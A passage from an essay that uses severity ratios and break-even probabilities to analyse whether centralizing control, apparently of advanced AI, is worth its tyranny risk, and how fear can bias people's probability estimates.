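A severity ratio can settle the choice by itself only if it is extreme. Suppose the fall in catastrophe risk and the rise in tyranny risk could each be anywhere between two and ten percentage points. The break-even ratio then lies between 0.2 (2 ÷ 10) and 5 (10 ÷ 2). Wherever the true probabilities fall in that range, someone with a severity ratio below 0.2 should centralize and someone with a ratio above 5 should not. The agent who counts only permanent loss has a ratio of 10, and so should not centralize. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive and has a ratio of 0.5, or who counts both disasters equally, needs to know more about the probabilities.

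An agent whose ratio falls inside the range can still choose by minimizing expected loss. If every value between two and ten points is equally likely for both changes, each change averages six points. The break-even ratio is then 1, so an agent with a ratio of 2 should not centralize. If the two changes are independent, there is only about a 14% chance that the true break-even ratio is above 2 and this choice is a mistake. Better evidence would also narrow the range. If both changes were known to be between four and six points, the break-even ratio would be between 0.67 and 1.5. A ratio of 2 would be above that whole range, so the agent should not centralize.

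### When values colour the probabilities

The test assumes that people can estimate probabilities without being influenced by what they fear, and they may not be able to. Someone who dreads dictatorship may easily imagine how a coup would succeed, and may look harder for reasons why controls on terrorists would fail. Howard and the commenter on Felix's post both expect centralization to do little good and a lot of harm, while Felix expects the reverse. None of the three says that centralization would work well against attackers and would probably also lead to abuse, although nothing makes that combination unlikely. The more completely a monopoly excludes others, the better it should work against attackers and the more likely it should be to lead to abuse.

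This pattern does not prove bias. A writer who sees strong considerations on both sides is less likely to publish a confident essay. Knowledge can also produce both the fear and the estimate, since someone who has studied secret police forces may fear them more and understand better how they work. The Delphi study has a similar problem because its experts rated only their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues note that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in. That could inflate both figures, or one more than the other.

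Even moderate bias can reverse a choice. On the base-case numbers, someone with a severity ratio of 1 should centralize, because the break-even ratio is 1.5. If fear of tyranny leads them to expect centralization to raise the risk of tyranny by six points instead of four, and to lower the risk of catastrophe by four points instead of six, their break-even ratio drops to 0.67 and they reject centralization, though they would still sincerely say that the two disasters are equally bad.

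Fixing the probabilities would expose this, because the same person would choose to centralize under the base-case numbers. They might then raise their severity ratio to avoid that conclusion, so it is better to write the ratio down before working out what it implies. Another safeguard is to ask people for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as how many months an open-weight model will take to match a restricted one. If people with high severity ratios kept predicting shorter gaps than occurred, there would be good reason to discount their other doubts about exclusion. Predictions about permanent rulers can't be checked this way, and a person's values are likely to influence them most.
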